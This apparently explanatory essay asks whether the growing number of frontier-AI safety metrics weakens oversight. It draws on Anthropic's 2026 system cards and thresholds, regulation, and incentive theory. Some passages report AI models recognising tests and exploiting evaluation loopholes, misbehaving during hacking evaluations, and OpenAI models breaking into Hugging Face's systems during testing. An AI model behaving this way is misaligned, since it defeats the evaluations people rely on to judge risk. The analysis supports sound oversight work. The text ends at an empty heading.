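# When too many safety metrics weaken oversight of frontier AI

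## What safety metrics are and what having too many would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the companies that build them judge how dangerous they are largely by testing them. Company staff and outside experts test a new model in biology, hacking, deception and other areas, and use the scores to help decide whether to release it and with what protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated policies for doing this in 2025. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

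The tests, scores and reports have multiplied along with the practice. More measurement often means more safety. But governments have measured their own agencies intensively since the 1980s, and public administration researchers have found that even a large set of indicators can reveal little about an organisation. The same could happen in AI oversight.

### From a test score to a release decision

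This example uses one dangerous capability, help with biological weapons, to show how the parts fit together. The model is Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026.

Safety metrics come from evaluations, which are tests or studies of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports several biology evaluations of one model. On two long virology tasks that asked it to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from beginning to end, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. When asked to design DNA fragments that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Each of these numbers is a metric, or indicator, meaning a number or rating that stands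 for something an overseer cares about.

Anthropic set a minimum score for "notable" capability on each test, at 0.80 for the virology tasks and at the experts' average for the image questions. The model cleared both, but this has no automatic consequences. Those are tied to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a company says it will add safeguards or reconsider release. A company sets out these thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for these weapons. A model passes the known-weapons threshold (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It passes the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) if a well-funded team could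 use it to develop and deploy a new one without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, according to the policy.

No formula converts the scores into a verdict on whether a model has passed a threshold, so people have to decide. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question. On known weapons, the company found it hard to be certain and treated the model as having passed. On novel weapons, it concluded that the model fell short, even though the model had exceeded the level set for notable capability on both relevant automated tests. On one of these, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, the model's average result beat at least three quarters of 57 human specialists. Anthropic gave more weight to experts who had worked with the model. The biologists among them rated its help at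 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and testers found few new ideas, weak strategic judgement and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them.

Anthropic then released the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for everyone, has filters that block risky biology requests, while Mythos 5.1, for organisations and individuals that Anthropic had vetted, has looser filters. Anthropic explained all this in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a new model. It also publishes periodic risk reports, which give its judgement of the combined risk from all its models; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. For regulators, the company keeps a separate compliance framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.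 Its verdict on novel weapons also applies to the matching tier of that framework, so the company's account of its legal compliance rests indirectly on a few biologists' ratings.

### Metrics that companies collect, publish and act on

The number of metrics behind that decision depends on which ones you count. Companies collect more metrics than they publish, and not every metric they publish can trigger a decision.

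Anthropic doesn't publish all the metrics it collects. It tracks how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which bears directly on another of its thresholds, but it acknowledged redacting many of those measures from the public risk report. Some of the metrics it does publish have very little effect on its decisions. Anthropic published the result of the DNA-screening exercise for completeness, but doubted that it meant much and planned to retire the test. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had saturated (scores had bunched near the top) and used simulated people instead of real ones.

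A metric can trigger a decision only if a rule links the two, such as "act if any one test fails". The closest thing to such a rule in Anthropic's policy is its threshold for AI research, which counts as passed if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Applying it still takes judgement, but outsiders know roughly what to look for.

An overseer could therefore face two hundred published metrics and no triggers, or two hundred metrics that support two triggers. Anyone who complains of too many metrics should say whether they mean published metrics or triggers. Cutting the published list might only leave outsiders with less to read, without changing decisions inside the company.

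### Who answers for the decision

Accountability exists when a named person or body must explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. A company that publishes numbers to people who can do neither is transparent but not accountable.

In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of the company's board, to request outside review of risk reports. The trust also approves the reviewers and must receive regular briefings. Everyone else is in a weaker position. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the risk reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

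In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons, based on the public evidence. But they objected that it rested on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, with no disclosed third-party check. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the model's successor in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) also agreed but asked what kind of higher number would have changed the verdict. Without an answer, a critic can dispute the company's judgement but can hardly show that it broke its own rule.

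### Three complaints about long lists

Indicator proliferation means that indicators have become too numerous for their users to weigh or act on. People who warn about it tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

One claim is that overseers have too little attention to absorb many metrics. Past some number, a regulator or board member stops weighing each result and relies on a familiar few. If so, people who see a long list should make worse decisions than people who see a short list about the same case, or should miss a bad result that they would have caught in the short one. The claim is wrong if their decisions hold steady or improve as the list grows, or if specialist staff can divide up the reading without missing anything important. The relevant count is the number of metrics the overseer has to read. For an outsider, that is the number published, and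 for a company's board it may be much larger.

Another claim is that having many metrics lets people pick the convenient ones. A company with forty results can lead with the ten that look good, or decide afterwards which of them counted. Evidence would support this claim if it showed that companies dropped tests mainly after unwelcome results, or reinterpreted ambiguous ones mostly in favour of release. It would count against the claim if companies named the decisive tests beforehand, reported all of them, and retired reassuring tests as readily as alarming ones. Single cases seldom settle the matter. For example, Anthropic stopped running a set of automated tests of AI research skill once recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Dropping a test that every new model passes makes sense because it carries little information, but it was also convenient here because the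 results had started to suggest danger. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the replacements could produce equally worrying results, and the company redacted some of them.

The remaining claim is that having many metrics leaves no one answerable for the overall judgement, because each team is responsible only for its own test. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands. The claim would be supported if investigators often could not identify who had made a bad decision, and if this happened less often when fewer metrics had informed the decision. The comparison is needed because an organisation with three metrics can also have nobody in charge, in which case the number of metrics is not the cause. It would be evidence against the claim if a named official signed the overall judgement and was held accountable for mistakes, however many metrics there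 were.

Two of the remedies work against each other. A one-page summary gives people less to read but lets its writer choose what to include. A duty to publish every result limits selective reporting but gives people more to read. Naming someone to sign has neither drawback and works with a list of any length. This is some reason to suspect that the complaint about responsibility is not about the number of metrics.

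### The danger of measuring too little

Short lists of metrics fail just as seriously. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002), the best-known account, describes a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. The paradox arises because indicators become less informative over time, and the paper, following earlier work by Meyer and Gupta, describes four ways this happens. Everyone improves until the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad. People learn what the indicator covers and focus on that, regardless of what happens to the rest. Weak performers leave, which narrows the differences. Finally, people may ignore differences that still exist. Saturation in AI tests is close to the first.

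Their example from the British National Health Service involves a target, which is a level of an indicator that an organisation is told to reach. No patient was to spend more than two years on a waiting list for an operation, and average waiting times fell. But waiting time was counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed those consultations, so patients waited as long as before. An indicator can also understate performance. Dutch police solved a falling share of crimes while they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more of them. The indicator did not reflect that crime had become more violent and that more offenders were acting in groups.

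Van Thiel and Leeuw count minimal accountability requirements among the causes of the paradox. In Britain and the Netherlands, public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministries had few reporting duties. The Dutch bodies' annual reports typically listed spending and output, and rarely included measures of quality. Using a few indicators that cover only part of the work makes the paradox more likely, especially if the indicators never change. So does letting an organisation design its own indicators, a risk relevant to Anthropic, which runs most of its evaluations in-house. But Van Thiel and Leeuw also warn that heavy use of indicators teaches staff what their superiors look at, and they conclude that too much or too little emphasis on indicators can produce the paradox. They don't specify how many indicators would strike the right balance. Their evidence, drawn from cases and other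 scholars' findings, is enough to establish that both failures happen, but not how often or which is worse.

The most obvious risk of tracking too few AI safety metrics is that a serious problem goes unmeasured. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a problem that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report and downgraded its own verdict from February. Scores for what a model knows about viruses could not have revealed that the filters were off, but a routine count of the traffic passing through them probably would have. A short list is also easier to game, because a developer can prepare for a few known tests and raise its scores without improving safety.

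### Goodhart's law

The waiting-list story is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. The law is now usually worded as: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in their summer 2026 essay, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, that the law applies more strongly in AI than elsewhere. To cheat on emissions tests, Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran, whereas an AI model may come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

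The essay is an argument, not a study, and it goes too far in treating benchmarks as direct inputs to what a model optimises. This is true when test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with GPT-4, but much less so when the tester keeps the questions private, which is why the RNA task used unpublished sequences. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a company that wants to release a model gains from a low score instead of a high one, so the concern is that it will test half-heartedly. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the humans in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, and asks Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing power. It does not allege that anyone held the model back on purpose.

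These problems are not a reason to use fewer metrics. Gasser and colleagues object most to the composite score, a single number made by weighting and adding several metrics, because a model can improve on one dimension and worsen on another while the total hides both changes. They would keep several metrics that constrain one another. In automated hiring, for example, one metric tracks accuracy, another compares selection rates across groups, and a third checks that performance holds up on different data. They would also put a sunset clause on every major evaluation framework, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still tracks what it should, and they want standing reviews of the metrics themselves. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite similar advice from Meyer and Gupta to use multiple, varying and uncorrelated indicators.

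"Uncorrelated" is the hardest condition in that list to meet. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, every test it recognises may mislead in the same direction, and ten such tests could offer little more protection than one. Redundancy is the degree to which metrics repeat the same information or share the same flaw, and counting the metrics does not measure it.

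## How many tests, thresholds and reports exist, and who must read them

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seventeen capability thresholds between them. Anthropic published at least eight system cards that year, one of them 319 pages long. The companies publish far more results than they have thresholds that can change a decision. Counts like these can describe how much material there is, how many layers it comes in and who receives it, but they can't establish that the volume does harm. That depends on whether people make worse decisions when they have more to read.

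### Thresholds at three companies

The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. OpenAI was still judging new models by its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The table counts every capability level at which one of these companies promises a response.

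| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 (known, novel) | 2 (High, Critical) | 2 (one critical, one tracked; also covers nuclear and radiological) |
| Hacking | 0 | 2 (High, Critical) | 1 critical |
| Manipulating people | 0 | 0 | 1 critical, labelled exploratory |
| Automating AI research | 1 | 2 (High, Critical) | 2 critical |
| Models escaping human control | 1 | 0 | 1 tracked |
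| Total | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Google's tracked levels, new in the April version, cover harm that would be significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds that warn when a model may soon reach one of its five critical levels. Counting those would bring its total to at least twelve. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. That response may be just to move the alert threshold, if the company thinks the model is still far from the critical level.

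The three lists overlap less than you might expect from their totals. All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons and for automating AI research, but only Google has one for manipulation. Anthropic's September system card has fourteen pages on hacking, although its safety policy has no threshold for it.

Even thresholds with similar names can have different criteria. Anthropic's AI research threshold is passed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Google's automation threshold is about automating the work of any team at the company that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost. Its acceleration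 threshold requires AI progress to speed up "substantially" but gives no number. If both companies tell a regulator that no model has passed the AI research threshold, they are therefore making different claims.

A threshold can also exist without a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical levels. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

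*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve have provisions on accountability, nine on how often to run evaluations and eight on when to halt development. But the accountability provisions can differ greatly. Anthropic assigns decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In the one paragraph on governance in its current framework, Google promises clearly allocated responsibilities and leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or a committee.

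### The tests under each threshold

The number of tests depends on the counting rule. Here, a test, exercise or review counts as one evaluation if the company describes it under its own heading or as a separate item, however many scores it produces.

By that rule, Anthropic's September card on Mythos 5.1 has seven evaluations for the two weapons thresholds. Three cover known weapons, two cover novel ones, and two exercises with human experts cover both. For AI research it has four: a benchmark called CoBench, a group of internal measures of research speed, an index of general capability, and outside testing by METR. The evidence on models escaping control is mostly in a separate chapter, which has fifteen tests and reviews under their own headings. That makes 26 evaluations for four thresholds. Counting every score separately would give a far higher total, because the DNA-screening test alone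 checks five criteria for each of ten pathogens.

Much of the card has little to do with the thresholds. The threshold verdicts take up 31 of its 210 pages, while 49 cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), 27 its welfare and 40 its general ability at tasks such as coding and office work. Anthropic treated two of the four thresholds, those for known weapons and for escaping control, as already relevant to the model. Only the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research were still open yes-or-no questions.

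These questions are hard because the results are difficult to weigh against each other, rather than because there are many tests. Anthropic reported four evaluations relevant to novel weapons: the expert ratings, the two automated tests and a tabletop exercise. In the exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had sixteen hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists' teams, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists using the model had largely closed the gap in this scenario, though specialists still caught technical details that the model missed. Because there were only five teams and none of the specialists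 was a world leader, the exercise provides little evidence on whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons scientist. A reader has to weigh it against modest expert ratings and two automated results above the level for notable capability. The list of results gives no guidance on how to do that, and adding a fifth would not help unless Anthropic had said beforehand how much it would count.

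Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and is organised mainly by threshold. Google spent about eleven pages assessing the model against its manipulation threshold, five on the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and two on hacking. Google describes manipulation research as nascent and its own manipulation threshold as exploratory. The page counts may reflect how much explanation a new method needs, and they are a poor guide to which risks are greatest.

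### Repetition from card to card

A reader who follows one company's reports sees much of the same material repeatedly. In 2026 Anthropic issued cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by early June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, the 5.1 models in September and the 5.2 models in November. Its main conclusions hardly changed. In June, July and September, it treated its strongest models as able to help with known weapons but not as crossing the threshold for novel ones, and each time it found that they did not cross the AI research threshold.

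The changes that mattered were small changes in wording. In June Anthropic called its verdict on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July it rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", because its models had misbehaved during hacking evaluations. That one-word difference was the most important news about alignment in several hundred pages, although Anthropic did put it in the executive summary and explain it.

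Experienced readers cope by looking for what changed. Mowshowitz, who reviews each card at length, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he would skip whatever had not changed much, and that with 319 pages one has to say "okay sure" at some point and skip things. He took the same approach in November. This is sensible but poor at catching omissions, because when a company retires a test, the next card contains nothing new to notice. Anthropic announced that it would drop the DNA-screening test from later cards, so attentive readers had warning. Without such a notice, a reader would have to compare the two cards' lists of tests line by line.

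### Five kinds of document at one company

System cards are only one of the layers. Anthropic now produces at least five kinds of safety document, with different schedules and readers.

| Document | How often | Who receives it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Five versions from February to July 2026 | The public | Comment; the board approves changes after consulting the trust |
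| Roadmap of safety goals | Whenever the company meets or changes a goal | Full-time staff, board and trust; the public with redactions | Compare progress with the goals |
| Risk report | Every three to six months | Two executives, then board and trust; at least 200 staff in full; the public with redactions | The executives decide; the trust can request outside review |
| System card | With each new model | The public | Comment |
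| Legal compliance framework | California requires a yearly review | Regulators and the public | Regulators can enforce the underlying law |

The order in which people receive Anthropic's risk report matters more than its length, because a shorter report would not currently give later readers an earlier say. Company experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and settle any plans that depend on it. They then send it, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. When outside reviewers take part, they receive the report within a week of the board and have thirty days to comment. Anthropic hopes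 that future outside reviews will be finished before the board's review.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has passed the AI research threshold and the redactions hide something a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic has not found that any model has passed that threshold.

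Some of the documents make oversight easier. The August risk report's chapter on models escaping control fills more than 65 pages, but Anthropic arranged it as an argument with eight numbered claims, such as "Threat modeling is sufficient". A critic can attack one claim and show what follows if it fails, which is hard to do with a collection of scores. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company's roadmap also set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would at least match all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026. It judged the result itself, but the goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, so outsiders could see what would have counted as failure.

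OpenAI has also split its commitments between two documents. In May 2026, it announced a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for manipulation or loss of control, so the list of dangers an overseer sees depends on which document they read. Anthropic's separation has a similar effect. In its September card, the company measured an influence-campaign test against a "Tier 2" manipulation threshold that does not appear in its safety policy.

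GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to voluntary frameworks that companies had already written. Lawmakers turned parts of those frameworks into legal duties, and companies then wrote second frameworks to show how they comply.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The EU gives its regulator the strongest powers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice offers a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the chapter sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also sends a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the European market, and reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The public may see only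 summaries. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, which the state passed in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework, review it every year and publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. A system card can serve as that report, so developers need not write a separate one. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek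 penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The emergency office receives the confidential material but has no power to approve a model or block its release.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to handle the reports. Once the act takes effect, a single serious incident could require reports to three governments on three timetables. These reports would contain roughly the same facts, so counting them would overstate how much information they provide. The duplication may still be useful, because an office that fails to react might be embarrassed if another does.

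*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement its law. It treats the law as a way to produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, and gives public bodies the means to check what they disclose. On this view, a large volume of disclosure is part of the law's purpose, but the arrangement fails if nobody verifies it.

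According to the study, two early choices will shape California's approach for years: how detailed company frameworks are and how incident reports are sorted. Officials can hold a company to a detailed framework, but they must keep up with its revisions, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. A vague framework is quick to read but almost impossible to breach. A low threshold for reporting incidents could bury serious cases among trivial ones, but raising it lets companies decide what the state hears about. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more concerned about too little information than too much. They want California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to strengthen the community of people able to evaluate models. The study is also relevant outside California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar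 approaches.

### Reading is cheaper than checking

The September card takes seven hours to read at a brisk two minutes a page. Eight cards of 319 pages each would take about 85 hours, or just over two working weeks. A regulator with even a small specialist staff can read that much, but board members, legislators and journalists mostly can't, and they depend on summaries or on people like Mowshowitz. The claim that overseers have too little attention is therefore plausible for part-time readers, but much less plausible for an office with staff employed to read the cards.

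Checking the results takes far more work than reading them. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had been gathering the human scores for Anthropic's RNA test since 2018. Repeating the tabletop exercise would mean recruiting biologists, model specialists and independent graders. No official can check the results from a system card alone, however short and clear it is.

The outside evaluators who might do the checking are short of time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported complaints from some testers that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Good tests are also becoming expensive to build. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on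 unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed much of this to companies granting access voluntarily, so that testers "have to stay on their good side". That is a separate problem from having too many metrics. A company that halved its list of tests would save outsiders some reading but would not have to give them another week with the model. Cutting tests could make matters worse if the company dropped the ones that outsiders could repeat. But if outside testers have only a few days, a long list leaves them less time for each test, and they would do better to agree in advance on the two or three results most worth checking. These accounts come from a few testers who spoke to a journalist, and they do not show how common such short deadlines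 are.

Safety tests and reports can also come too late. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine models before the run-up to release. System cards come too late for that. Anthropic promises an analysis within thirty days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, and California receives its summaries every quarter, so both can arrive weeks after the danger begins.

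## Theory: when one more measure helps and when it hurts

In principle, an overseer should want every measure that carries new information. Economists proved a version of this in the 1970s for an overseer who gets the extra measures free and combines them in the best possible way. Real overseers don't meet those conditions. Later models drop the conditions one at a time, and in each model an extra measure can do harm in a different way.

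### The informativeness principle

The case for more measures goes back to *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). In its model, a principal, such as an employer or an insurer, wants an agent to take care but cannot observe that care. The principal sees only an outcome, which depends partly on luck, and ties the agent's pay to it. A second signal allows a contract that leaves both of them better off if, and only if, it gives information about the agent's conduct that the outcome doesn't.

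Let a be the agent's action, x the outcome and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a). In that case, once the principal knows x, the probability of any particular y does not depend on the agent's action. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, though the machine can also fail because of a part outside his control. An owner who learns which part failed can pay more when the repairman was not to blame, which makes it cheaper to motivate the same effort.

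Even a very noisy signal is worth having, because the overseer can give it very little weight, but giving it too much weight can make the overall estimate worse. Suppose one test has an error variance (the average squared error) of 1, and a second test, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, has an error variance of 9. A plain average of the two has an error variance of 2.5, much worse than the first test alone. Giving the first test nine times the weight of the second reduces the error variance to 0.9, slightly better than the first test alone.

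*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper, reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust finding in its field and that it has influenced work on pay, insurance and regulation.

 

The proof depends on more than the signal being free. Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may not help if the principal can use only simple contracts, such as straight-line formulas or steps. A capability threshold is a step, since a model either passes it or doesn't. A new signal must also add something to all the signals the principal already has, and the proof doesn't show how much it adds. Safety overseers rarely set anyone's pay, but the same logic applies to a simple decision about release. A regulator who can ignore a result with no downside, and who weighs the rest correctly, will not make worse decisions on average after receiving it.

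### Effort moves to what the overseer rewards

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends Holmstrom's single-task model to an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its leading example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

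When an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only the first, the best reward for the first is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the agent withdraws from the second task for each extra unit spent on the first. The more the tasks compete for the agent's time, the weaker the reward should be. The best reward can even be negative, which means the principal should discourage a useful activity that she can measure perfectly.

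Rewarding one task can reduce the value of a team's work as a whole. Suppose a safety team will work ten hours on a model without a bonus and doesn't mind how it divides the time. It can run capability tests, which the overseer sees, or look for gaps in the monitoring of real users, which the overseer doesn't see. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, so neither task is worth anything without the other. An even split gives a value of 5. If the overseer pays for tests, the team might work sixteen hours, all on tests, and the value would fall to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract contains no performance reward.

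This is a reason to add measures if they cover neglected tasks. An overseer who could also see the monitoring work could reward both. A count of the traffic through Anthropic's biology filters would have been one such measure. *The use and usefulness of performance measures* (Propper and Wilson, 2003) reached a similar conclusion from evidence on public services. Public bodies have several aims and answer to several masters, so they need a range of measures, and whether each one is published should depend on its purpose.

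When an important task is hard to measure, the theory favours weaker rewards for the tasks that are easier to measure. This works only if the agent will do some of the unmeasured work anyway, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, and a company racing to release a model may not. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose restricting what the agent can do, because banning a competing activity also frees effort for the neglected task. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a rule that no outside traffic may bypass the filters, which doesn't require anyone to measure the company's effort.

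The same paper is relevant to the problem of many hands. In its model, when a principal divides many small tasks between two agents, each task should have one responsible agent, and the easily measured tasks should go to one agent and the rest to the other. Making both agents answerable for the same task exposes both to the risk of bad luck on it without increasing their effort. Separating tasks by how easily they can be measured lets the principal reward the first agent strongly without drawing the second away from work that is hard to measure. These results concern people who do the work. They apply less clearly to who should sign a release decision, because a second person might catch a mistake, and the model leaves out that benefit.

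### Fifty tests can be worth little more than five

Suppose now that nobody games anything and several tests all measure the same danger. Each has the same error variance, which we can set at 1, and the errors of any two tests have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n tests is n from the tests themselves plus n(n − 1)r from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

r + (1 − r)/n

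More tests shrink only the second term. The first is error that all the tests share, and no amount of averaging removes it.

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.314 | 0.706 |

At a correlation of 0.7, going from five tests to fifty lowers the variance only from 0.76 to 0.706. Two tests with a correlation of 0.3 give a lower variance than any number of tests with a correlation of 0.7. An overseer with money for one more test should look for one that would fail for different reasons than the existing ones, such as a trial with human experts to complement a set of automated questions.

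The correlation that matters is between the tests' errors. Researchers can more easily measure how scores correlate across models, but two tests may rank models alike because both are accurate, which would be no reason to drop either. A flaw that all the tests share, such as a model's ability to recognise them, is more worrying because it could make their average precise but wrong.

### Trigger rules and false alarms

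Averaging scores makes little sense when tests measure different dangers, since a good score on hacking doesn't offset a bad one on biological weapons. The alternative is to act if a model fails any one test. But a safe model will sometimes fail a test by chance, so each added test makes a false alarm more likely.

If an overseer runs 20 tests with independent errors, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on a safe model, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A safe model therefore sets off at least one alarm about 64 per cent of the time. To bring the overall rate back to 5 per cent, the overseer must raise each test's threshold for an alarm until its false alarm rate is about 0.26 per cent.

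The stricter cut-off misses more real dangers. Suppose a danger shows up on only one test, where it raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations (two and a half times the typical size of the random error). With the original cut-off, that test catches the danger about 80 per cent of the time, but this falls to 38 per cent once nineteen unrelated tests have made the stricter cut-off necessary.

The problem is smaller when the tests' errors are correlated, because false alarms then tend to fall on the same models. The next table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the danger shows up on only one test.

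| Correlation between errors | False alarms if each test keeps its 5% rate | Rate per test that holds the total at 5% | Chance that the test catches the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.26% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.65% | 51% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |

So correlation makes extra tests less useful in an average but less costly under an "any test" rule.

An "all tests" rule, under which the overseer acts only if every test fails, has the opposite weakness. It almost never raises a false alarm, but it almost always misses a danger that appears on only one test. Even a danger that shifts all 20 scores by 2.5 standard deviations would set off every test only about 1 per cent of the time if the tests are independent, or 43 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.7. Under this rule, a company could make action less likely by adding tests, so anyone who reads a long list of evaluations should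 ask how many must fail before the overseer acts.

An "any test" rule does not necessarily need a low false alarm rate. If a false alarm means a week's delay and a missed danger could kill thousands of people, an overseer may accept the 64 per cent. That rate becomes a problem if people start to ignore alarms, or if each alarm stops a release outright. The overseer can avoid much of this problem by keeping each test's 5 per cent rate but repeating any test that fails, with fresh and independent errors, and acting only if it fails again. The overall false alarm rate then falls to about 5 per cent, and the chance of catching the danger on the one test is about 65 per cent instead of 38. A safe model needs one extra test on average. Google's alert thresholds, which lead to a closer assessment before anything else, have a similar structure. Repeating a test does not help if the repeat has the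 same flaw as the first, as it would if the model recognised both as tests.

### When every goal has a veto

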